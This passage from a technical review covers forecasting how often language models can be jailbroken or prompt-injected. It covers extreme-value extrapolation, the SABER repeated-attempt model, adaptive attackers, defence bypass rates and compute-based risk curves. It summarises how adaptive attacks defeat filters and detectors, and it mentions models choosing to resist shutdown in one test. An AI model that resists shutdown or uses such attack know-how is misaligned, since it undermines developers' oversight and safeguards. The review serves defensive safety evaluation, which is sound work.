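−log n = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

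and converting back gives the forecast probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). The formula printed in the paper by Jones and colleagues has log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study the same method and give the version derived here.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so making a query ten times rarer adds about 0.41 to the score. Continuing at that rate gives:

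| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 0.26 | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore work about one time in eight, a probability of 0.13. Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.58. The formula with the misprint would have given 0.99. Multiplying p by ten at each step would have given a probability of 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10 at a million.

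### Three forecasts from the same line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which they forecast to be pₙ. This risk matters most when someone who finds the query with the highest probability can reuse it.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the forecaster finds the n at which pₙ equals the threshold and takes 1/n. In the example, about one query in 47 million should work more than half the time. A developer could use this figure to judge how long a search for a dependable jailbreak might take, if users keep drawing queries from the same source.

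The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The forecaster simulates the n probabilities, drawing most of them from the test results and the highest ones from the line. Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to cause a failure. In the example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries causes a failure 13% of the time, but the thousand riskiest together would cause about five failures on average, with about a 99% chance of at least one.

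### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues ran their main experiments on ten chemical and nine biological substances. They had an AI model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each substance, all designed to draw out dangerous information. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst query in separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models that Anthropic had developed them from.

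Measuring every elicitation probability by sampling answers would have taken too much compute, so in most of these experiments the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, but it understates the danger because a model can give the same information in many other words.

They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses the curve's far end as the forecast. The average errors were as follows, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

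| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three because it was fitted to only the riskiest queries, whereas the many harmless queries determined the shape of the baseline's tail. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries also helped the line more, reducing its error in worst-query risk by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, compared with less than 0.1 for the baseline.

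Forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. These percentages give a more favorable impression than the average error, which was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error barely changed the chance of success on a single attempt, though it would matter to someone making a million attempts.

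The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This makes the line the better choice on this measure for a cautious developer, but an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line tends to overestimate.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term for the substance. They used tests of up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's risk in deployments of up to 10,000. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. The method also predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst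 query worked less than half the time in the test but more than half the time in deployment.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on failures that don't involve an attack. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each one. Some answers were misaligned, such as choosing to resist a shutdown. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, and the baseline's by 0.12. When they combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods performed about equally well.

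Red teams could also use the forecasts to decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues imagined a team that could buy many queries from a cheap AI model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecasts from small samples gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the choice made a more than 100-fold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

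In all these experiments, as the method assumes, adversaries did not adapt and the source of queries did not change. The largest deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but their experiments do not show that it does.

### When the tail bends or hides something

The forecast can fail even when the queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum trace its error to several causes. One is chance, because the line depends on only ten scores. With so few scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, chance tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high. This may be one reason Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

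A curved tail causes a different error. The forecast will be too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The worst errors can occur when the test happens to lack a rare kind of query that poses the highest risk in deployment, because the line then describes only the common kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that any prompt would lead a model to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability in a second set of 2,050, about eight times as many. That forecast was about 60 times too low.

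Forecasts for other measures on WildChat erred in the opposite direction. Those for an automatic toxicity rating, for instance, were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that such scores level off near a maximum while the line continues past it. Always adding the same margin therefore can't make the method safe, because the right correction depends on the model and the kind of failure.

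Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version meant to alter the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They acknowledge that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, and they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in the training.

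A forecaster can also do without the line. Angell and colleagues estimated the elicitation probabilities of 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest. If a share F of the test queries has a probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of the test queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries does is 63%. The predictions were reliable and did not depend on the shape of the tail. But if no test query exceeds the threshold, the formula gives a forecast of zero for any number of new queries. Forecasting a level of risk that the test never reached requires an assumption about the tail.

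### Repeated attempts at the same requests

An attacker may care more about getting an answer to one specific request than about the worst of 100,000 queries. Feng and colleagues developed SABER for this case. It forecasts ASR@N, the attack success rate after N attempts at each request.

Assuming that all requests are equally hard overestimates the success rate after many attempts. In practice, the easy requests succeed first, and those that remain are harder than average. Suppose 20% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. If all were equally hard, each further batch of 100 attempts would leave 80% of the remaining requests unsuccessful. After 1,000 attempts, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, would be left, so the estimate of ASR@1000 would be 89%, which is too high.

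Suppose instead that each request has its own probability θ of success on a single attempt. θ accounts for all variation between attempts, including the attacker's wording, the model's answer and the grader's verdict. The chance that N independent attempts at a request all fail is (1 − θ)^N, and averaging this over all requests gives 1 − ASR@N. The forecaster therefore needs to know how θ varies across requests.

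Feng and colleagues assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at θ is proportional to

θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The two parameters α and β set its shape. For large N, the number that matters more is α, which describes the requests with θ close to zero. The smaller α is, the more requests almost never succeed. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

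1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The same formula holds at the n attempts of the test, so dividing one by the other removes C:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator because it starts from a success rate that the test measured directly. With ASR@100 at 20% and α at 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests for which every attempt fails, from 80% to 40%. The forecast for ASR@1000 is therefore about 60%, compared with 89% if all requests were equally difficult. At 10,000 attempts, the forecast is about 80%.

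The forecaster estimates α from the number of successes for each request, by choosing the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. This avoids the common mistake of estimating each request's θ as successes divided by attempts, which gives zero for any request that never succeeded in the test. A forecast based on those zeros assumes that these requests will never succeed. But by the rule of three, a request that failed on all 100 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 3%, and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

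Feng and colleagues compared SABER with this simple method on their 159 requests, using three attack methods, two models and two automatic graders. They forecast ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request and checked the forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per request. Across the twelve combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. In several combinations the true rate was close to 100%, which makes forecasting easier. SABER's largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of its twelve forecasts were too low, usually by a small amount, so it tends to make models look slightly safer than they are.

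A developer with a limited budget gains more from adding requests than from making many attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With real data and 100 attempts per request, cutting the list from 159 requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

The formula also works in reverse. The number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate T is

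N ≈ n · ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − T))^(1/α)

In the example, reaching 95% would take about a million attempts per request. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.3, it would take about 10,000. A larger α means that success grows faster with more attempts, although a comment in the paper states the opposite. Feng and colleagues tested this version in three cases, using 200 attempts per request. They predicted that attackers would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach 95%, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for forecasts of a million attempts because the numbers predicted were so close to the 200 attempts tested.

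### Why rankings reverse

An attack that leads after one attempt can fall behind after many. The success rate after one attempt depends only on the average of θ, while later success rates also depend on how θ is spread across requests. For example, an attack that always works on 30% of requests and never on the others has a 30% success rate however many attempts are made. Another attack has a 5% chance of working on each attempt, whatever the request. Its success rate starts at 5%, reaches about 30% after seven attempts and is above 99% after 100.

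Real attacks differ less sharply, but the same thing happens. The two attacks that changed places on GPT-4.1-mini in Feng and colleagues' tests were ADV-LLM and a method called Text Augmentation. With one of the two graders, the fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for Text Augmentation. Putting the fitted values of α and β into the beta model gives these success rates:

| Attempts per request | ADV-LLM | Text Augmentation |
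|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |

The measured rates at 1,000 attempts were 75% and 93%. ADV-LLM succeeds quickly on some requests and hardly ever on others, so extra attempts help it less.

Rankings of models can reverse for the same reason. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, but to more requests after that.

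### Requests that may never succeed

Under a beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. But a given attack may never work on some requests, perhaps because a filter blocks them every time. If it never works on 40% of requests, ASR@N cannot exceed 60%. The example forecast would reach that limit at about 1,000 attempts and continue to 80% at 10,000.

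Feng and colleagues offer a version of their formula with a separate share of unbreakable requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which applied the beta model to a different attack, needed such a share because many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. This share is hard to estimate because, after 100 failed attempts, a request that can never succeed looks the same as one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, even though their chances of success over 100,000 attempts are very different.

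The beta distribution could also err in the opposite direction. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success probabilities follow a log-normal distribution across requests, and that success rates do not follow a clean power law in the number of attempts, N. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with success probabilities extremely close to zero than a beta distribution does, so attacks on the last requests would succeed after fewer attempts than SABER predicts.

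Feng and colleagues found that the beta distribution fit acceptably in nine of their twelve combinations. In the other three, the results were borderline, or too many requests succeeded almost always or almost never. Their forecasts were still fairly accurate in those three, which suggests that the distribution's exact shape matters little for a tenfold extrapolation. It matters more for longer extrapolations, because distributions that look alike over 100 attempts can differ greatly in how many requests have success rates near zero.

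### The conditions both methods need

Both methods assume that later attempts come from the same source as the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately violated this assumption in their password game by fitting the line to the mildest family of prompts and using it to forecast the results of the others. The average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. A user who changes approach after each refusal also violates the assumption. For SABER, the source includes the list of requests and the method of attack, so an α measured for one attack can't be used to reliably forecast the results of another.

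The model, its filters and its system prompt must also stay the same. This is easy to overlook when the test leads to repairs. Suppose a developer trains the model to refuse the ten riskiest queries in the test. Those ten scores determined the line, so the old forecast no longer applies. A valid new forecast requires fresh queries from the same source, because the model may now refuse the original ten while still answering similar ones.

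Finally, the test must be large enough to sample the part of the distribution that determines the forecast. A forecast for the worst query depends on the most dangerous queries. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. SABER's forecast depends on the most resistant requests, and the test needs enough attempts to show how much their chances differ. The cheaper estimates of elicitation probability in the previous section let a developer test more queries for the same money.

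A developer can partly check the extrapolation before release by forecasting the worst of 1,000 test queries from the results of 100, then comparing the forecast with the results that were held back. Repeating this with different groups of 100 shows how much the forecast depends on chance, and a consistent error in one direction suggests that the tail bends away from the fitted line. This check can't reveal a dangerous kind of query that is missing from all 1,000. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing such checks on live traffic after release.

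## Testing whether the extrapolation survives users who adapt

The extrapolations in the previous section assume that users do not adapt to the model's answers. When they do, the size of the error depends mainly on how much each answer reveals.

### Why earlier answers change later odds

When the query distribution q stays fixed, every attempt has the same chance P of producing a failure, so the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. An adaptive user's q changes from one attempt to the next, and the chance of a failure changes with it. Let Pₜ be the chance that attempt t produces a failure when none of the earlier attempts did. The chance of at least one failure in n attempts becomes

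1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

A test with a fixed list of queries measures only P₁. Extrapolating from P₁ to n attempts assumes that P₂ through Pₙ all equal P₁.

Small changes in the chance of failure from one attempt to the next add up. Suppose P₁, the chance on the first attempt, is one in 1,000. If the chance never changes, 100 attempts have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one failure. If the user learns from each refusal and makes each attempt 5% more likely to produce a failure than the one before, that rises to 93%. If the user tries the best ideas first, so that each attempt is 5% less likely to produce a failure than the one before, it falls to about 2%. All three users have the same chance on their first attempt, so a fixed test can't distinguish them.

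Software testers have the same difficulty with fuzzers, programs that test software on automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour as a species and forecasts how many more species further testing would find. Most of its methods assume that the probability of generating an input of each species stays roughly constant. Many fuzzers break this assumption by concentrating on inputs similar to those that have already revealed something new. *STADS* calls the resulting error adaptive sampling bias.

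A forecaster can sometimes restore the assumption of independence by counting whole sessions instead of single queries. If an automated attacker starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, the sessions are independent draws, even though the queries within a session are not. A hundred such sessions can support a forecast for a thousand more by the same attacker. This stops working when the attacker carries lessons from one session to the next, as people do.

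### From a billion tries to thirty

An extreme case shows how much feedback can matter. If all the possible queries are numbered from one to a billion and the model fails on exactly one of them, a user who picks queries at random needs about a billion tries on average to find it. A developer who tests a million random queries will almost certainly see no failures. Anyone who knew the true failure rate would give a user with 1,000 random tries a one-in-a-million chance of finding the failure.

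Now suppose each refusal also reveals whether the weak query has a higher or lower number. The user can start in the middle and discard half of the remaining possibilities with each query. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, this user always finds the weak query within 30 queries. The one-in-a-million forecast was correct for the random user but not for this one.

At the opposite extreme, every refusal is identical and gives no hint about how to find the weak query. The user can avoid repeating queries, which cuts the average to about half a billion tries, but nothing else helps. In this case, the extrapolation holds to within a factor of two, however clever the user is.

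Between these extremes, the number of queries depends on how much information each answer carries. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a lower bound on the number of queries N that an attacker needs in order to identify one of K possibilities:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂K − 1) / I

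Here ε is the chance of error that the attacker will accept, and I is the average number of bits that each answer reveals about the target. When K is large and ε is small, the bound is roughly log₂K divided by I. For the invented model, log₂K is about 30, which gives:

| Information per answer | Queries needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 bit (higher or lower) | 30 |
| 0.1 bit | 300 |
| 0.01 bit | 3,000 |
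| 0.00000003 bit (only whether this query worked) | A billion |

A hundredth of a bit of information per answer is too little for a person to notice in any single refusal, but an attacker who can extract and combine it across answers can cut the search from a billion queries to thousands.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler formula for yes-or-no targets, log₂(1/ε) / I. It gives a rough idea of how many queries are needed, but it can't be a strict minimum. An answer that fully reveals a yes-or-no target carries one bit, so one query is enough, yet the formula gives about seven when ε is 1%.

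The experiments covered seven language models and three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. Adaptive attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's scores for possible next tokens needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. Across the seven models, halving the information per answer roughly doubled the number of queries, as the formula predicts. Attackers who only reworded the request needed far more queries, and access to the token scores made no difference because these attackers did not use the scores.

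A forecast therefore applies to a specific interface as well as a specific model. If a developer tests a model with its reasoning hidden and later shows the reasoning to users, the old forecast may be too low by a factor of ten or more, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) comes close to the case where answers reveal little to an attacker. It tests a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that a model will read while working for another person. An attacker who sees only the model's output gets an ordinary-looking answer and can't tell whether the hidden instructions had any effect. The defence stopped 94% of injected instructions in a fixed test and 87% when another AI model adapted its attacks to the defence. The share that got through roughly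 doubled, from 6% to 13%, but most comparisons of fixed and adaptive tests show a much larger increase.

### Fixed tests compared with adaptive ones

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. More recent studies help show when the gap between reported and adaptive success rates is large, and how much of it comes from adaptation.

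*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences in simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The fixed attacks were standard templates. The adaptive attacks revised the injected text in response to the defended model's behaviour, usually over dozens or hundreds of queries. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

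These figures do not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the two tests used different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were too expensive for that, so they ran on 40 cases in which the undefended model had already proved vulnerable. Results for individual defences help to separate the two effects. These are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over all the attacks of each type:

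| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Repeating the user's task after the retrieved text (Sandwiching) | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Filtering the retrieved text (PIGuard) | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Comparing with a second, hidden run (MELON) | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Training on known injections (MetaSecAlign) | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Training on varied, machine-generated injections (RETA) | 2.9% | 2.9% |

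The choice of vulnerable cases probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because there is no gap without a defence. The gap appears for three of the defences that had almost stopped the fixed attacks. PIGuard cut the success of fixed attacks by nine tenths but gave no protection on average against adaptive ones. RETA, which He and colleagues developed themselves, had no gap on this measure. The right correction factor here ranges from one to ten, so a forecaster can't correct a fixed test by multiplying its result by a standard factor.

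In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a wider range of failures. Their system uses one AI model to write tests and another to judge the answers. After each answer, the system updates its estimate of where the target model is weak and uses it to choose the next test. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category of risk once and found no failures. The thirteenth test showed the first sign of weakness, and the system then aimed 58 of the remaining tests at the two weakest categories. This is the change in q that the formula describes, and a forecast based on the first 12 tests would not have accounted for it.

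Using 4,090 existing test cases, Zhang and colleagues compared this adaptive search with sending the original prompts unchanged. Adaptive search found a higher failure rate in nearly every comparison across seven leading models. The gap was widest where the original prompts had produced almost no failures, especially in tasks with tools.

Another experiment used one target, Kimi K2.6, and varied the challenger and the judge. With the original prompts, between 0% and 5.5% of tests counted as failures, depending on the judge. With adaptive search, the rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The choice of challenger accounted for 74% of the variation between runs and the choice of judge for 6%. As challenger, GPT-5.5 produced failures in 58% of tests on average, compared with 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

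Zhang and colleagues warn that these rates describe what the search found and do not estimate how often failures occur in use. The adaptive search spends most of its tests on weak areas. It also covers a broader range of problems, including unsupported claims and needless refusals, so part of the gap comes from testing different things. The study gives strong evidence that adaptive search finds more failures, but it reports no confidence intervals and gives only weak evidence of how many more a given group of real attackers would find.

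A near-zero failure rate on a fixed test is therefore a poor basis for a confident forecast about users who search for failures. Developers may have trained the defence on attacks similar to those in the test, or chosen it because it did well on them. Either would make it look better on the test than on the queries an adaptive user eventually reaches. A 3% failure rate also has more room to rise than a 33% rate.

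In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), automated attackers tried to get three Anthropic models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, while an adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests. The comparison favours the adaptive search because each of its attempts was a series of queries. But even if every template success had been on a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only 1.0% and 0.2% of requests.

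Franco also tried rewording each request persuasively, once, with no feedback. This worked on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5. Against the newer Fable 5.1 it worked on 7.6%, close to the 8.8% for adaptive search. So an attacker with the right method could achieve most of adaptive search's success rate on Fable 5.1 without using the model's answers. Successful adaptive attacks usually needed only one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. In the formula, Pₜ rose quickly and then fell.

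Adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than fixed ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three attack programs to develop attacks against an undefended version of Google's Gemini 2.0, then tried those attacks on eight defences. They then reran the programs with each defence in place, so that the programs could adapt to it. The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the fixed ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of program and defence, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave noisy feedback that misled the search, even though the model was still vulnerable.

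If an adaptive attack succeeds less often than the original attack, that is a sign of a weak search, because a real attacker could have kept using the original. A forecaster should therefore use the higher of the two success rates for each defence.

Users can also get past a safeguard without trying to adapt to it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested a detector of unsafe inputs against an attack program that responded to the model's refusals but not to the detector. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of them. Evaluations usually score detectors on how well they rank unsafe inputs above safe ones in a fixed collection. In use, a detector has a single threshold, and an attack succeeds if it moves an input below that threshold, however well the detector ranks other inputs.

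### Worst case, average case or cost

Researchers disagree about what to measure when attackers adapt. In one view, common in computer security, only the strongest attacker matters. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, because it should measure the defence and not the limits of whoever tested it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) adopts this as a rule, reporting only results from an adversary who knows the defence and identifying the one defence that could not be attacked adaptively within the study's budget. Copying strengthens the case for this view, since many people can use a method that only one person was able to find.

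Forecasters can't observe the strongest possible attacker. A test that finds a way through disproves a claim that the model is secure, but if it finds none, a better attacker may still succeed. The worst case is also a poor way to compare models. If a determined expert can eventually break two models, both get the same result, even if one takes an afternoon and the other takes six months. The worst case also doesn't give a support team a failure rate to use in planning for next month.

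Others prefer average-case rates because developers can measure them and check them against what happens after release. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They point out that the main alternative, searching for failures during evaluation, also relies on assumptions about how results will generalise, and they suggest weighing the two approaches against each other.

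This is a good argument for ordinary users, whose behaviour changes slowly and doesn't depend on where the model is weak. It is much weaker for users who search for failures, because their average reflects last month's methods and safeguards, and one discovery can change it suddenly.

The third candidate is the effort needed to break the model. Cryptographers call this the work factor, and it resembles the measure of effort that Littlewood and colleagues wanted to use instead of time. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure it in computation. They point out that an attack success rate after ten queries counts all queries equally, even though one attack may use many times as much computation per query as another.

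Their main tool is the risk-compute curve, which they draw separately for each combination of model and attack. The attack gets up to λ steps at each harmful request and stops when it succeeds. For each value of λ, they record two numbers:

- the risk, which is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within λ steps;
- the compute, which is the average number of arithmetic operations spent per request, including those of the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

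Increasing λ from one to ten traces out the curve, with compute on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical. A curve that rises steeply near the left edge belongs to a model that is cheap to break. To summarise it, Ehghaghi and colleagues use the compute at which the risk first reaches 50%. These are their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations per request, where B stands for billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model):

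| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Increase from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation using the model's weights | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Repeated rewriting by another AI model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

Because attackers can choose their method, the lowest figure in each column matters most. That figure rose less than threefold, though the first row alone would suggest that larger models are far more secure. After ten steps, the templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model and 99% of requests to the smallest.

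Even the 20-fold increase in computation comes mostly from the larger model's size rather than better resistance. Each step of the most compute-intensive attack runs the target model more than a hundred times, and the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so the computation would have risen roughly 15-fold even if the attacker had needed no extra steps. An attacker who uses a model through its developer's API pays the listed price instead, which need not be proportional to the computation used.

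Two models' risk-compute curves can also cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the attack that rewrites requests to compare a 4B model with a version that had received extra safety training. The safety-trained version was easier to break than the original when the attack used little compute but harder when it used more, so a comparison at a single level of compute would have missed the reversal.

There are two main objections to measuring cost. First, Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not really secure if someone can overcome it in a day with a cluster of ordinary processors. The cost can also be small, since Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing a highly successful attack against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Second, a measured cost reflects only the cheapest attack anyone has tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested open models of at most 8B parameters, allowed at most ten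 steps, and used no attacks designed to overcome a particular defence. They expect such attacks would make the models look less robust.

Cost is still the most useful of the three for forecasting searching users, because a forecaster can compare it with what those users are able and willing to spend. A $10 cost deters almost nobody, while $100,000 rules out the novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Worst-case testing helps by finding cheaper attacks that, if missed, would leave the cost estimate too high.

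### Holding out whole users and methods

In the check at the end of the previous section, the forecaster held out single queries and forecast their results from the rest. That check can't show the effect of adaptation, because the held-out queries come from the same users and methods as the others. The forecaster can make the test much harder by holding out all queries from certain users and every version of certain methods.

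Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show how much the choice of data split can matter in a related problem, choosing the safest model from a pool. They picked the model that gave the fewest harmful answers on one part of a set of 393 requests, then compared it on the rest with the model that would have been the best choice in hindsight. When they split the requests at random, their pick answered an extra 0.3% to 3.0% of requests harmfully, depending on pool size. When they held out whole categories of harm, the excess was 4.5% to 11.3%. On a set of tasks with tools, holding out whole groups of tasks made the excess seven to nine times as large as a random split did.

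Even though no one was adapting in these comparisons, a change of subject was enough to make a random split look far too optimistic. The *CART* results are a reason to hold out users as well, since the choice of challenger changed the failure rate more than fourfold on average.

A full test has five steps:

1. The forecaster collects attempts from many searching users, who may be people or automated attackers, and records who made each attempt, by what method and with how much effort. Paid contests are one source of such data.
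2. The forecaster sets aside some of the users and methods completely, and fits the extrapolation to the rest.
3. Before the held-out users begin, the forecaster writes down what share of them should succeed within 10, 30 and 100 attempts. From then on, the model, its safeguards and the grader stay fixed.
4. The forecaster divides the held-out users into two groups at random. One group writes all its queries in advance, without seeing any answers. The other sees each answer exactly as the product would show it, and adapts.
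5. The forecaster compares the results of both groups with the forecast.

The test includes a group without feedback to separate two causes of error. If that group's results differ from the forecast, the new users or their methods differ from those in the original data. If only the group with feedback differs from the forecast, the cause is adaptation. This distinction matters because, in Franco's results for Fable 5.1, a good method without feedback did nearly as well as an adaptive search.

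Suppose the forecast is that 10% of users will succeed within 100 attempts, and we test it on two groups of 30 new users, giving feedback to only one group. We would expect three successes in each group. Instead, four users succeed without feedback and 15 succeed with it. Chance could easily explain four successes, but not 15. The extrapolation therefore held for new users without feedback, but was much too low for users who could adapt.

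The forecaster can also express the error as a number of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 10% success rate after 100 attempts would mean a 0.105% chance per attempt, and a 50% success rate would mean 0.69%. Each attempt with feedback was therefore worth about 6.6 attempts without it. This ratio could be used to correct other forecasts if it stayed constant, so the forecaster should also calculate it after 10 and 30 attempts. If it rises from 2 to 4 to 6.6, users are still learning, and applying 6.6 to a forecast for 1,000 attempts would probably give a rate that is too low. If it levels off, a modest extrapolation is more defensible.

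The number of users limits the precision of the result, however many queries they send. With 15 successes among 30 users, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%. If none of the 30 had succeeded, the true share of successful users could still be nearly 10%. Recruiting more users is therefore usually better than asking the same users for more attempts, unless the aim is to measure how quickly they learn.

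A stable failure rate is not enough to show that testing can stop. Zhang and colleagues compared seven judges, keeping GPT-5.5 as the challenger and Kimi as the target. The cumulative failure rate barely changed between 225 and 285 tests with any of the judges, but it settled at 28% with one and 77% with another. Each judge's verdicts guided the search as well as scoring it, so the same challenger followed different paths, and more tests along one path would not have revealed the results of another.

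A forecast that passes this test still applies only to attackers like those who took part. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states the equivalent condition for software, where an estimate of the remaining risk covers attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. If the held-out users were hobbyists who spent a weekend on the model, a forecaster has no grounds for applying the result to a paid team that can work on it for three months.

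## Estimating how fast failures are found from bug bounties and contests

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for faults that they find and report. When the product is an AI model, the fault is often a jailbreak, and the records show what many searching users tried and roughly how long they spent. A contest gives the same kind of data but has a closing date. A forecaster can turn either into a discovery rate:

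discovery rate = new working methods found / search effort

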